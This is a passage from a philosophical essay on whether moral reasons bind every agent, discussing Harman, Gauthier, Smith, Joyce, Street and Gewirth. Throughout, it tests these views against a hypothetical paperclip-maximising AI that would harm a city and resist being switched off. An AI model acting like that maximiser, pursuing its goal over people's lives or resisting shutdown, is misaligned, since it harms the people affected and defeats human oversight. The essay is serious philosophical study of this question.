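Nicholas Sturgeon thinks moral facts can explain things without any reduction. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, retells his reply using the names from Harman's later version, in which Jane sees Albert burn the cat. Suppose ordinary moral views are roughly right. If Albert's act had not been wrong, he would have been doing something different, such as washing the cat, and Jane would not have judged it wrong. So her judgement depends on whether the act is wrong. But this kind of dependence is weak evidence of explanation.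 If there had been no thunder, there would have been no lightning and the barn would not have burned down, but the thunder did not start the fire.

Sturgeon's allies have better examples, such as the claim that racial oppression caused protest in apartheid South Africa. But the paperclip maximiser could accept that explanation and use it to predict unrest near its factories. Showing that oppression has effects does not show that the maximiser has a reason to avoid it, whereas Harman's reduction at least deals with reasons directly.

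### Reducing reasons to reasoning

Harman first considers a simpler reduction. A good knife cuts well and a good heart pumps steadily, and these are plain facts because knives and hearts have functions. Perhaps, similarly, a person ought to do whatever satisfies the relevant interests. But interests can conflict. Suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients, who each need a different organ, by cutting up one healthy man. Most people think the surgeon must not do it, but no obvious fact about the interests involved yields that verdict. If we defined "ought" as whatever satisfies the most interests, the surgeon ought to cut the man up, and Harman observes that we would no longer be using the word in its ordinary sense.

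In the book's eleventh chapter and in *Moral Explanations of Natural Facts* (1986), Harman prefers a reduction based on the agent's own reasoning. If Albert morally ought to leave the cat alone, he has sufficient reason to do so. He has such a reason if correct reasoning would lead him to that decision. Reasoning is correct because of a natural fact about how reasoning works, which a psychologist could in principle describe without moral words.

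In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) says that a person has a conclusive reason to do something if there is warranted reasoning that would end in a decision to do it, and that the person could carry out if sufficiently informed, intelligent and rational. He suggests that such reasoning makes roughly the smallest changes to the person's existing intentions, beliefs and desires that will bring them into a certain sort of coherence. Suppose a nurse has promised to work on Saturday and then remembers that her sister is getting married that day. Swapping her shift would disturb her intentions and desires less than missing the wedding. A nurse who disliked her sister might reason equally well and go to work. Williams's internal reasons also depend on where deliberation starts.

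One way to describe correctness in natural terms is to compare reasoning to a heart. Reasoning can go wrong through confusion or oversight, much as a heart can falter. For machines, though, this model makes correctness depend on other people's purposes, because Harman holds that makers and users determine what an artefact is for. If the maximiser's designers meant it to serve people, it is faulty in the way a blunt knife is faulty. But that gives the maximiser no more reason to spare the city than the gladiators' code gave Celadus to leave the sand on the ground. Coherence among the agent's own attitudes is a better standard for Harman's purpose, because an agent cannot dismiss it as someone else's standard.

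The reduction does answer the explanatory challenge. Suppose Albert stands over the cat with the petrol can, remembers the cat he had as a boy, thinks about what he is doing and puts the can down. He stopped because he reasoned soundly from things he already cared about. On Harman's account, that is what it is for him to have a reason to stop, so the reason helps explain what Jane sees.

Someone might grant that correct reasoning would lead Albert to stop, yet still wonder whether he ought to stop. Many philosophers have taken this objection, called the open question argument, to refute any reduction of this kind. Harman replies that a person who knows no chemistry can wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is.

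"Correct" is an evaluative word too, and Koons argues that facts about justification are as causally idle as moral facts. When I say that I believe something because it is justified, my belief that it is justified is what moves me. Harman therefore has to reduce correctness as well as wrongness. Koons thinks that anything that prevented the reduction of correctness in principle would also prevent the reduction of wrongness. That should encourage Harman, but someone still has to carry out the reduction of correctness. Harman leaves the "certain sort of coherence" largely undescribed and says the details are not important for his purpose.

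### The killer who has no reason to stop

If reasons depend on where an agent starts, some agents will have no reason to do what morality demands. Harman had already accepted this in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), which Stuart examines at length. Its central example is a contented employee of a firm called Murder, Incorporated. He grew up honouring the "family" and despising everyone else, and his next job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Harman says it would be a misuse of language to tell him he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because that would imply that our moral considerations carry some weight with him.

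Harman calls it an inner judgement when we say that someone morally ought to do something, or that it was wrong *of him* to do it. In making one, we imply that he has reasons which we endorse, and that these reasons come from attitudes he shares with us. Harman formalises this "ought" as a relation among four things: an agent, a type of act, some considerations and the agent's motivating attitudes. We can still call the killer evil or an enemy, and say that the killing was wrong, without supposing that he had any reason to refrain. Harman applies the same treatment to Hitler, and to intelligent aliens with no concern for human life. We would fight the aliens and destroy them if we could, but we would not say that they ought to behave differently. The same applies to the paperclip maximiser, which differs from these aliens only in its origin.

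The shared attitudes come from agreement, which can be unspoken. Harman thinks a morality exists when members of a group intend to act in certain ways on the understanding that the others intend the same. He supports this by observing that ordinary morality treats the duty not to harm people as much stricter than the duty to help them. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would give more help than they received, so people of unequal power would probably settle on a strong rule against harm and a weaker one about aid. That would explain why the surgeon may not cut up the man in Room 306, which the simpler reduction could not do, but it also means that the interests of the strong have partly shaped the rules.

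In the 1978 paper, Harman argues for relativism from two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance, a failure to think something through or some non-moral mental defect. The second is that people can differ in the basic demands they accept without any such failing. He cites professional criminals who kill for gain without qualms, and the Hopi, who according to the account he relies on did not accept as strong a demand against hurting animals as middle-class Americans did. Harman thinks the case for the first assumption is strong, though he allows that there may be no way to prove it. The second seems obvious to him, but he recognises that others will reject it.

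A critic might say that some general principle must explain why a demand binds one person and not another, and that this principle would itself be a universal moral demand. Harman agrees that there may be a universal demand, but says it is only the demand to be rational. That demand binds both the killer and his victim, but leads them to different conclusions about what to do.

Harman says in the opening sentence of *Is There a Single True Morality?* (1984) that it has always seemed obvious to him that morality arises from "some sort of convention or understanding among people", and that different people arrive at different understandings (quoted in Nuccetelli and Seay, *Naturalism, absolutism, relativism*, 2012).

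Harman's account of practical reasoning does well on the first three conditions set out at the start. Its standard, coherence, is not moral by definition, looks like something a naturalist can accept if somebody spells it out, and applies to every agent. But Harman gives up the requirement that reasoning lead to moral conclusions even for agents who start with the wrong goals. An ordinary citizen who reasons well will usually conclude that he should not kill Ortcutt, while the contented killer will decide to kill him.

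### Joyce's answer to Harman

Joyce agrees with nearly all of this, including the claim that some killers have no reason to stop. But Harman's moral demands don't apply to the contented killer, and Joyce thinks that making a moral demand means claiming that everyone has a reason to comply, whatever they want. Joyce can therefore accept that the agreements Harman describes exist, and that some people have reason to keep them, but still deny that they are morality.

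Harman's appeal to a "misuse of language" is the weakest part of his case. People often say that hired killers ought not to kill, without first asking what the killers care about. Stuart objects that Harman never argues against these everyday judgements, and adds that people have risked their lives to resist Hitler because of judgements that Harman would not count as fully moral. By 1978 Harman had retreated somewhat. He accepted that many people use moral words in a way that presupposes universal demands, and he limited his account of what those words mean to their use by relativists.

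He then asks what someone should do on discovering that the presupposition is false. She could stop using moral words, as people stop using racist terms once they see what those terms presuppose. Or she could keep the words and remove the false assumption, as Einstein did with "simultaneous" and "mass". Harman prefers the second option. Joyce's reply to Finlay's comparison with motion applies here too.

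Since Harman and Joyce both concede this much, their remaining disagreement is about what to do with a word. Harman's proposal seems reasonable for people who live under a shared agreement and want to keep talking about it, but Joyce better describes what most of them thought they were saying.

Joyce's demand for a substantive account of correct reasoning is also less of a problem for Harman than for a philosopher who promises that everyone would reach moral conclusions, because Harman makes no such promise. But he still needs such an account to say who is bound. The contented killer is loyal, honours his elders and presumably minds when someone shoots his friends. Whether coherence would require him to extend any of that to Ortcutt depends on how demanding coherence is, and Harman simply judges that it would not.

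### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier makes a stronger claim than Harman. He tries to show that an agent who takes no interest in other people's interests, and accepts no moral demands to begin with, still has reason to behave morally. In *Gauthier contractarian morality*, Moore quotes Gauthier's claim that morality emerges as "a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice". If Gauthier is right, Harman's killer has reason to behave morally as long as he wants something that cooperating with us would help him get, even if he doesn't already share our attitudes.

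Gauthier has to deal with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two merchants in different ports agree to exchange sealed crates. Each can send the goods or an empty crate, and neither can inspect the other's shipment before sending. They will not trade again, and nobody else will hear what happened.

| | The other sends goods | The other sends an empty crate |
|---|---|---|
| **You send goods** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
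| **You send an empty crate** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If the other merchant sends goods, you get 5 by cheating and 3 by being honest. If the other merchant cheats, you get 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. You get more by cheating either way, so two merchants who each choose their best reply will both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by being honest.

Gauthier calls someone who always picks the best reply a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to be similarly disposed and defects against everyone else. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in two stages. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because having it brings the highest payoff one can get in practice from dealing with others who have it. Second, once someone has acquired the disposition, it is rational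 to act on it.

Whether the disposition benefits those who have it depends on how well people can detect one another's dispositions. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate; otherwise, both send empty crates. Let *q* be the chance that a conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for another conditional cooperator, so that the defector exploits her.

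A conditional cooperator meets another with probability *r*, and then gets 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. She meets a defector with probability 1 − *r*, and then gets 0 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise. Her expected payoff is

*r*[3*p* + (1 − *p*)] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A defector gets 5 by exploiting a conditional cooperator, which happens with probability *rq*, and gets 1 the rest of the time. His expected payoff is

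5*rq* + (1 − *rq*) = 1 + 4*rq*.

Conditional cooperation pays better when 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 4*rq*. Moving the *q* terms to one side and dividing by 2*rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

The 2 is the ratio of what a defector gains by exploiting someone (5 − 1 = 4) to what two cooperators each gain by trading honestly (3 − 1 = 2). The other term reflects the danger of living among defectors. When half the population cooperates conditionally, *r* is 0.5 and the threshold is 2.5, so cooperators must be more than two and a half times as likely to recognise one another as to mistake a defector for a cooperator. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and the conditional cooperator expects 1.7 while the defector expects 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, the ratio falls to 2, and the cooperator expects 1.6 while the defector expects 1.8.

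The threshold rises steeply as cooperators become rare, from 6.5 when they make up a tenth of the population to 51.5 when they make up a hundredth. Self-interest can therefore sustain a cooperative society much more easily than it can start one. If nobody can tell cooperators from defectors, *p* equals *q*, so the ratio is 1 and defection is the better strategy at every value of *r*. Gauthier assumes people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

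That is a fair assumption about most people who live together, but a risky one about every capable agent. In the population where *r* is 0.5, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a single liar who fools conditional cooperators 60 per cent of the time expects 2.2 from defecting, against 1.7 from an honest disposition. A skilled strategist can also be skilled at seeming trustworthy, and one who is good enough at it has less reason to be trustworthy.

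The second stage of the argument is also open to question. When a merchant seals the crate, he still gains more by sending it empty, whatever the other merchant has done. Gauthier says that sending the goods is rational because it expresses a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Parfit's example of a man facing an armed robber counts against this. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so the robber's threats no longer work on him. What he does under its influence is still irrational, even though taking the drug was rational. In *Twenty-Five On* (2013), Gauthier gave up describing his contract in terms of constrained maximisation.

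Even if both stages succeed, conditional cooperation covers only part of what people expect of morality. Stuart objects that its grounds are inherently selfish. The honest merchant sends the goods because being that sort of person benefits her, and on Gauthier's argument the other merchant's loss gives her no reason to send them. This objection matters less for the maximiser, whose victims would presumably settle for being spared on selfish grounds. Gauthier's argument gives the maximiser a reason to trade honestly with the city if doing so would make more paperclips, but this requires the city to have something to trade.

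### When one side can simply take

Suppose one of the merchants owns warships. If the two do not cooperate, she can seize the other's cargo and get 4 instead of 1. Honest trade would bring her only 3, so she now loses by cooperating, even if everyone else is a conditional cooperator and all of them recognise one another perfectly.

Better recognition cannot help. Let *x* be what the stronger party gets without cooperation. Subtracting her payoff as a defector from her payoff as a conditional cooperator leaves

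*rp*(3 − *x*) − *rq*(5 − *x*) − (1 − *r*)*qx*.

When *x* is 1, this gives the earlier threshold. When *x* is between 3 and 5, none of the three terms can be positive, so no values of *r*, *p* and *q* make constraint advantageous. When *x* is above 5, she gets more by force than she could by cheating, so she has no use for the exchange.

The weaker merchant could offer better terms. Honest trade produces 6 in total, so he might propose to keep 1.5 and give her 4.5. She would then have a reason to agree, but he would be offering those terms only because she has warships. Gauthier tries to rule out such bargains by requiring the parties to start from what each could have had without making the other worse off, which would lower her starting point to 1. He argues that people will not willingly keep coerced agreements. But a party strong enough to take what she wants does not need willing compliance,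 and her own goals give her no reason to bargain as though she were weaker than she is.

Hume had noticed the same limit. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or to make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them nothing under the rules of justice. Hume could appeal to humanity because he was writing about people, who feel compassion. The maximiser feels none, so it has a reason to spare a city that cannot resist it only if the city is useful to it.

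Michael Smith (2024) considers this kind of result sufficient reason to reject both theories. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, he objects that Gauthier confines moral obligations to people with translucent minds, which leaves out many normal adults. He reads Harman as confining them to people with whom the speaker shares cooperative intentions, which leaves out adults whose moral beliefs differ radically from the speaker's and powerful, selfish adults who have no need to cooperate with anyone.

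This would not trouble Harman, who invented the contented killer to make the same point. Smith's complaint assumes that the killer has obligations, so it will not persuade a philosopher who doubts that. It is more damaging to Gauthier, because he set out to show that agents with no moral commitments have reason to accept moral constraint, and the agents his argument fails to cover include those with the greatest power to do harm. Like Gauthier, Smith wants to derive moral obligations without assuming any moral beliefs, but he wants them to bind every agent capable of reflection, including agents that need nothing from anyone else.

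## Smith: whether ideal reasoners would converge on the same desires

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to derive such obligations from an account of ideal reasoning. The book is the most direct attempt to meet Joyce's demand, although it appeared seven years before *The Myth of Morality*. The problem in the title is that three claims are each plausible but hard to hold together: that moral judgements concern objective facts, that they have some necessary connection with motivation, and that, as Hume argued, action requires a desire as well as a belief. Smith's solution was to treat the judgement that something is desirable as a belief about what people would want if they reasoned faultlessly.

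On Smith's account, an act is desirable if every ideal reasoner, meaning one with full information and a maximally coherent, unified set of desires, would want it done. The paperclip maximiser has a reason to spare the city if an ideal version of it would want the city spared. Smith thought all ideal reasoners would want the same things.

Smith treats the faultless version of a person as an adviser rather than a model to imitate. He imagines a man who wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would be better for this man in the long run than a chocolate, and his faultless counterpart would eat the apple. But the actual man can resist the chocolate only through a painful effort of self-control. If that effort would be too painful, his counterpart would want him to eat the chocolate.

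### What faultless reasoning requires

Smith asks which faults leave an agent open to what he calls reasoned criticism, and he tries to describe them without using moral words or assuming anything outside nature. Some are faults in the agent's beliefs about how to achieve things. An ideal reasoner's beliefs contain no errors or relevant gaps, and they fit together. Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that this is a higher standard than making good use of the evidence. Someone who leaves a building when the fire alarm sounds acts sensibly even if nothing is burning, but an ideal reasoner would have known there was no fire. The standard is naturalistic as long as truth, evidence and knowledge are naturalistic too.

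An agent's desires for means should also match its desires for ends. A woman who wants to see her brother and thinks the night bus has an even chance of running should want to catch it about half as much as if she were certain it would run. This is a proportion between psychological states, and a theory of means-end rationality can describe it without mentioning value.

Smith takes another standard from Williams. Suppose a man has never pictured living by the sea and has no desire to live there, but would want to if he pictured it vividly. Smith interprets his fault as incoherence between two dispositions, because someone disposed to be pleased by the thought of a thing should also be disposed to bring it about. Both dispositions are ordinary psychological facts. Sobel adds that Smith excludes depression, apathy and other debilitating states. A psychologist could identify these states by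 their effects on deliberation, as long as they don't include indifference to other people.

Final desires, which Smith calls intrinsic desires, should be suitably general and form a set that is as coherent and unified as possible. A doctor might have separate, unconnected desires to relieve the pain of her patients, her neighbours and the dog next door. A general desire to relieve pain would unify them and extend her concern to strangers. Generality and unity are structural features of a set of desires, so a naturalist can accept this standard too.

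People who meet all these standards could still want very different things. The maximiser meets them easily, because its single final goal applies at every place and time and has no other final goal to conflict with. This makes its desires more unified than any human being's. Smith therefore added that an ideal reasoner's desires must not be arbitrary. Truth is the standard that keeps beliefs from being arbitrary, but desires are neither true nor false, so Smith proposed that a desire is non-arbitrary if everyone whose beliefs and desires were otherwise beyond criticism would converge on it. This test appeals to nothing outside the natural world, because it requires only that many reasoners desire the same natural state of affairs.

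Smith brings in morality only when he classifies the desires that ideal reasoners would share. If they all wanted people to flourish, or wanted everyone to receive equal concern and respect, those shared desires would make such things morally desirable. Other shared desires would make things desirable in a non-moral way. Smith doesn't define good reasoning as reasoning that ends in concern for others, so he avoids the trick that Joyce objects to, but he then has to show that good reasoning does end there.

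### Why every possible reasoner counts

Smith required convergence among all possible beings whose desires survive criticism, because he thought agreement among actual reasoners could be arbitrary. Suppose everyone who ever lives wants only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but in another possible world everyone might want something else, and the moral facts there would be different, which is the relativism Smith wanted to avoid. Sobel remarks that convergence among actual humans would not be enough, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". So the maximiser is a relevant case even if nobody ever builds one.

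The convergence also has to be in what reasoners want, not just in what they believe about one another's reasons. If reasons depend on desires, ideal reasoners could all agree that the maximiser has reason to make paperclips and a doctor has reason to treat patients. Sobel describes this as convergence about each agent's reasons, and it can occur however much their goals conflict. It is also not enough for everyone to want something very vague, such as to live a good life.

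Tastes seem to be a counterexample, since some people prefer wine to beer and no argument will change their minds. Smith treats a taste as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that *if* she preferred wine, she would have a reason to go to a bar with good wine. This works for tastes but not for everything people care about. Sobel borrows a contrast from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Gibbard calls the second kind of commitment an ideal. People can also hold ideals that they do not think rationality requires, as when someone wants to dress fashionably even if she stops caring about fashion. Sobel concludes that Smith's ideal reasoners would have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and on all their ideals, including personal ones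 that have little to do with morality.

### How argument was supposed to produce agreement

Smith's 1994 explanation depends on the claim that it is incoherent to believe something is desirable and have no desire for it. Suppose a farmer who sees nothing wrong with keeping hens in tiny cages comes to believe, after a long argument, that their suffering is undesirable. If the argument is good, he has no grounds for dropping the new belief, so to be coherent he has to start wanting the hens to suffer less. Reasoning about values can therefore change final desires, which Hume thought reason could never do by itself. Motivational internalists and their opponents disagree about whether a belief of this kind must move every possible agent.

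Smith expected moral argument to improve as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking. Reasoners would give up unsupported claims, their beliefs about what is desirable would grow more alike, and their desires would change to match. Ideal reasoners would have all the same beliefs about what is desirable and all the same final desires.

The link between belief and desire can change the maximiser's desires only if its beliefs change first. To believe that sparing the city is desirable, in Smith's sense, it would have to believe that every ideal reasoner wants the city spared. But it can examine its own desires, find no error or incoherence, and conclude that at least one ideal reasoner wants only paperclips. It then has good grounds for rejecting the belief, so the link does not require it to change what it wants.

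### Joyce and Sobel on the missing convergence

Joyce spends much of two chapters of *The Myth of Morality* on Smith, the second titled "The relativity of reasons". His main objection is that the improved versions of two agents can still want different things, as those of Celadus and the maximiser would, because improvement starts from the desires each agent already has. Correcting beliefs and making desires coherent will remove some differences between agents, but need not remove all of them.

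It seems fair of Joyce to place the burden of proof on Smith, since Smith's claim covers every possible reasoner and a single exception would refute it. But to show that moral claims are untrue, Joyce must show that convergence fails, not just that it is unproven.

Joyce also objects that a person can fail to do what she has reason to do without being irrational, because she may lack the relevant facts. Smith now makes a similar distinction, and says that reasoned criticism covers more than what people ordinarily call irrationality. The distinction does not excuse the maximiser, which already knows what its factories are doing to the city.

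Sobel disputes an earlier step in Smith's argument, the claim that nobody has any reasons unless ideal reasoners converge. Smith argued that without convergence, people who seemed to disagree about reasons would be talking about different things, since each would mean "reasons for me". Sobel answers that two people can discuss a third person's reasons. Whether Anna has reason to change jobs depends on what she would want after proper deliberation, and two other people can be right or wrong about that, just as they can be about how red wine affects her body.

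Smith's other argument was that desires which depend on an arbitrary starting point cannot justify anything. Sobel replies that he likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and that this gives him a reason to choose it even if other rational agents have different desires. On Smith's account, if rational agents' desires did not converge, Sobel would have no reason to choose a flavour he likes over one that disgusts him, or even to avoid pain. This is a good objection to requiring convergence for every reason, but it does not help the moral rationalist, who holds that moral facts entail reasons for everyone. Sobel allows that if all reasons depend on desires, there are probably no moral reasons that apply to agents just because they are rational, which is Joyce's view.

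Smith also offers evidence that convergence would occur. He says that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people are converging on truths that are far from obvious but can be discovered by reasoning. He notes that argument has helped end moral disagreements that once looked permanent. Sobel replies that past agreement often had other causes. Some of the arguments were bad, some were aimed at people in no position to object, and some succeeded because the speaker was persuasive. Many took place among people who already shared a moral education and used words like "cruel" and "brave", which assume some shared moral judgments.

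Smith's hopes about secular ethics further weaken this evidence. If religion used to prevent moral reasoning from developing freely, then agreement that people reached on religious grounds is little evidence of where free reasoning leads. Sobel says that Smith would need a series of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Even a long series of such cases would involve only human beings, whose common capacity for sympathy might explain the agreement, so it would be weak evidence about a mind that never had that capacity.

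### The ideally coherent Caligula

Gibbard also supplied the best-known possible exception to convergence, an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula. The philosopher Sharon Street uses the example to defend the view that an agent's reasons follow from their own values. Her Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about what his victims feel, his plans serve his goal efficiently, and none of his other values conflict with it.

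Caligula does well by Smith's standards. Vividly imagining torture pleases him, and he is disposed to bring about what pleases him. His desire to torture is general, since he does not care who suffers, and it unifies his other desires. He does not need to deceive himself about anything. Street accepts that such a person would have most reason to torture people, however repellent the rest of us find it, and that our own values give us reason to stop him.

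A defender of Smith could say that we are only assuming Caligula to be faultless. We can also tell a story about a mathematician who finds the largest prime number, but the story does not show that there is one. Euclid proved, though, that supposing a largest prime leads to a contradiction, and nobody has found a comparable contradiction in supposing that Caligula is faultless. Until somebody does, the example supports Joyce's stronger claim that convergence fails, because Caligula appears to meet every standard Smith described except agreement with everyone else.

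The full information that Smith requires is information about means, as he himself emphasises, so Caligula can have it without believing that suffering is bad. If we also required knowledge of what is desirable for its own sake, Caligula would fail the test, but only because we had already decided what was desirable and included that in the definition of a good reasoner.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

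Caligula is easy to dismiss as a monster. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith uses two respectable philosophers to explain why his argument failed.

The example concerns reflective equilibrium, the standard method of reasoning in ethics. As Smith describes it in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, a person starts with confident judgements about particular cases and looks for general principles that would justify them. She then tests the principles on new cases and revises whichever judgement or principle seems less credible, until her judgements and principles fit each other and the rest of her beliefs. For example, someone who thinks we should always save the most lives may also think that Harman's surgeon must not cut up the healthy man. She has to give up the principle, limit it or change her mind about the surgeon.

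The method can leave unreasonable starting judgements in place. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose initial judgements include a moral requirement to kill people at random from time to time. Such a person might follow the method perfectly and end up with a coherent set of beliefs that still includes the requirement, but that coherence would not make the belief reasonable.

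According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, David Lewis was willing to start the method of reflective equilibrium from any opinion, while most philosophers admit only considered judgements. In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that the method is stronger if it assesses distorted commitments along the way instead of excluding them at the start. They think critics concentrate too much on starting points and overlook how the method is holistic and social. Their answer is reasonable for most people, since someone with one terrible belief usually has many decent ones that count against it, but it works less well for Caligula, who has no decent beliefs.

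Discussion with other people does not guarantee agreement either. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises carefully, finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them, and reaches equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who thinks an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Their final desires differ along with their beliefs.

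Suppose Shinger and Shcanlon discuss the surgeon who could kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients. Shinger says that everyone's life counts equally, and that our horror at the killing is a useful habit that misleads us in such an artificial case. Shcanlon says that the healthy man could reasonably reject a principle that allows doctors to take his organs, and that adding up the benefits to the five patients ignores his objection. Each can explain why the other went wrong, but neither explanation persuades anyone who doesn't already accept its premises.

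If both of them are ideal reasoners, ideal reasoners do not converge. Smith therefore has to show that at least one of them is not ideal, and he can't do so by finding a mistake in logic, because neither has made one. One of them must have started from premises that lacked rational credibility. The attempt to say which premises have it leads in a circle:

1. Something is desirable only if ideal reasoners would converge on wanting it.
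2. Ideal reasoners are those who reason well from credible premises.
3. Credible premises are those from which good reasoning leads to knowledge of what is desirable.
4. To find out which premises those are, we have to know already what is desirable, which by the first step depends on what ideal reasoners would converge on.

It is as if two thermometers gave different readings and someone proposed trusting the accurate one, after defining the temperature as whatever accurate thermometers agree on. That definition may be consistent, but it doesn't help us choose between the thermometers or show that there is a temperature at all.

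Smith saw this danger in 1994 and suggested that people who reason from bad premises are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. But Shinger did not copy his opinions from a group, and he considered Shcanlon's objections before rejecting them. Whether he was arrogant to persist depends on whether he ought to have been persuaded. Smith now admits that he never explained how to identify either fault without first deciding which desires ideal reasoners would share.

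Smith also could not rely on the idea that ideal reasoners would know any moral facts there are. That idea is part of moral rationalism, and it implies that *if* there are moral facts, ideal reasoners will agree about them. Smith needed to argue in the other direction, from agreement among ideal reasoners to the existence of moral facts.

Shinger and Shcanlon would both spare the maximiser's city, so their disagreement alone does not show that good reasoners fail to reach broadly moral conclusions. The problem for Smith is that he has no independent test of premises. If he cannot say what is wrong with Shinger's starting point or Shcanlon's, he cannot say what is wrong with Caligula's, or with a maximiser's premise that paperclips are desirable and everything else is raw material.

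### What Smith gives up and what he keeps

Smith calls the vindication of morality at the end of *The Moral Problem* a failure and its route to his theory of value a "dead end". If ordinary morality implies that there are reasons every agent has, and such reasons exist only if all possible ideal reasoners would converge on the same desires, then the difficulty of arguing for that convergence suggests that moral rationalism is false. He is not surprised that some readers, including Joyce, think the book's arguments lead to an error theory.

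Smith also grants that the error theorist's challenge is legitimate. Scanlon holds that only ethical reasoning can establish moral facts, so doubts from outside ethics cannot undermine them. Smith disagrees because, if moral facts entail impartial and unconditional reasons for action, anyone with independent grounds for doubting that such reasons exist also has grounds for doubting morality. Even someone whose moral beliefs fit together perfectly would therefore still need to answer Joyce's challenge.

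Two of Smith's retreats make his position easier to defend. He no longer insists that non-moral reasons require convergence, so Sobel's objection about ice cream no longer applies. Smith now thinks it is no problem if ideal agents want to live in very different ways, since this leaves people free to choose how to live. He also now accepts that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he supposed, so philosophers who analyse moral words differently need not have misunderstood their own concepts. Finlay could therefore be right about what some speakers mean.

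Smith keeps much of his original theory, including the claims that what is desirable depends on what agents would want if they were beyond reasoned criticism, that a naturalist can explain such criticism, and that it applies to final desires as well as to beliefs about means. He still believes in categorical moral reasons, but no longer tries to reach them by refining the moral opinions people already have. He now starts from what it is to be an agent, and tries to show that any agent without certain desires, including a desire not to interfere with others, falls short as an agent.

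## Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith: deriving morality from what it is to be an agent

Constitutivism is the view that norms binding every agent follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. It starts from a difference between agency and the things an agent can give up. Someone who no longer wants to go to town has no reason to catch the train, and Celadus can abandon the gladiators' code. But an agent cannot deliberate about anything, including whether to remain an agent, without being one while it deliberates. If some norms came with agency itself, the paperclip maximiser could not escape them by pointing out that it only wants paperclips.

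The entry on constitutivism in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes the view as an attempt to ground the norms that apply to a thing in the nature of that thing. Belief may be an example. If a man sees rain but says he will go on believing it is dry because he likes dry weather, he is mistaken whether or not he wants to be right. A state that took no account of evidence would hardly be a belief. Constitutivists about action hope that deciding also has a standard of its own, and that an agent who ignored other people would fall short of it.

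Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, says the view promises "the holy grail of moral philosophy", an argument that each of us would choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances. The view might also satisfy Joyce, because a description of agency can have real content without using moral words or mentioning anything outside nature. Sylvan and Chang, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Practical Reason*, contrast the Kantian version with two rivals. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard explain reasons by principles that belong to practical reason itself. Humeans explain an agent's reasons by its desires, and Parfit and Scanlon hold that reasons can't be explained in non-normative terms.

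A derivation of this kind can fail by yielding norms that bind every agent but have too little content to be moral, such as "take the means to your ends". It can also fail because the moral norms it yields may bind only some agents, such as those who already feel sympathy.

### Gewirth: from having purposes to respecting rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that other people have rights. He did not try to prove directly that the rights exist. He tried to show that an agent who denies them contradicts something it already accepts by acting. Imagine a woman who is opening a bakery and reasons as follows:

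1. I act to achieve some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I could not pursue this or any other purpose without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
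6. So every agent with purposes has the same right. **Concern for others enters here.**
7. So I ought to respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as my own.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. The fifth step stops the baker from claiming a right for herself alone. If she said she had the right because she bakes well, she would have to admit that she'd lose it if she baked badly, even though she would need her freedom just as much. If she claims it because she is an agent, she has to extend it to other agents, just as a teacher who gives one pupil extra time for a broken wrist has to give it to the next pupil with a broken wrist.

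The maximiser can accept the first three steps. It acts for a purpose, thinks the purpose worth pursuing, and cannot achieve it without electricity, steel and the freedom to run its factories. It can reject step 4, which infers that it has a right to these things from the fact that it needs them. The maximiser wants the city's inhabitants not to switch it off, and will stop them if it can, but it need not think that they *ought* not to. A tennis player needs her opponent to miss, and tries to make him miss, without thinking that he ought to. If the maximiser generalises from its own case, it concludes only that every agent needs freedom and will probably fight for it.

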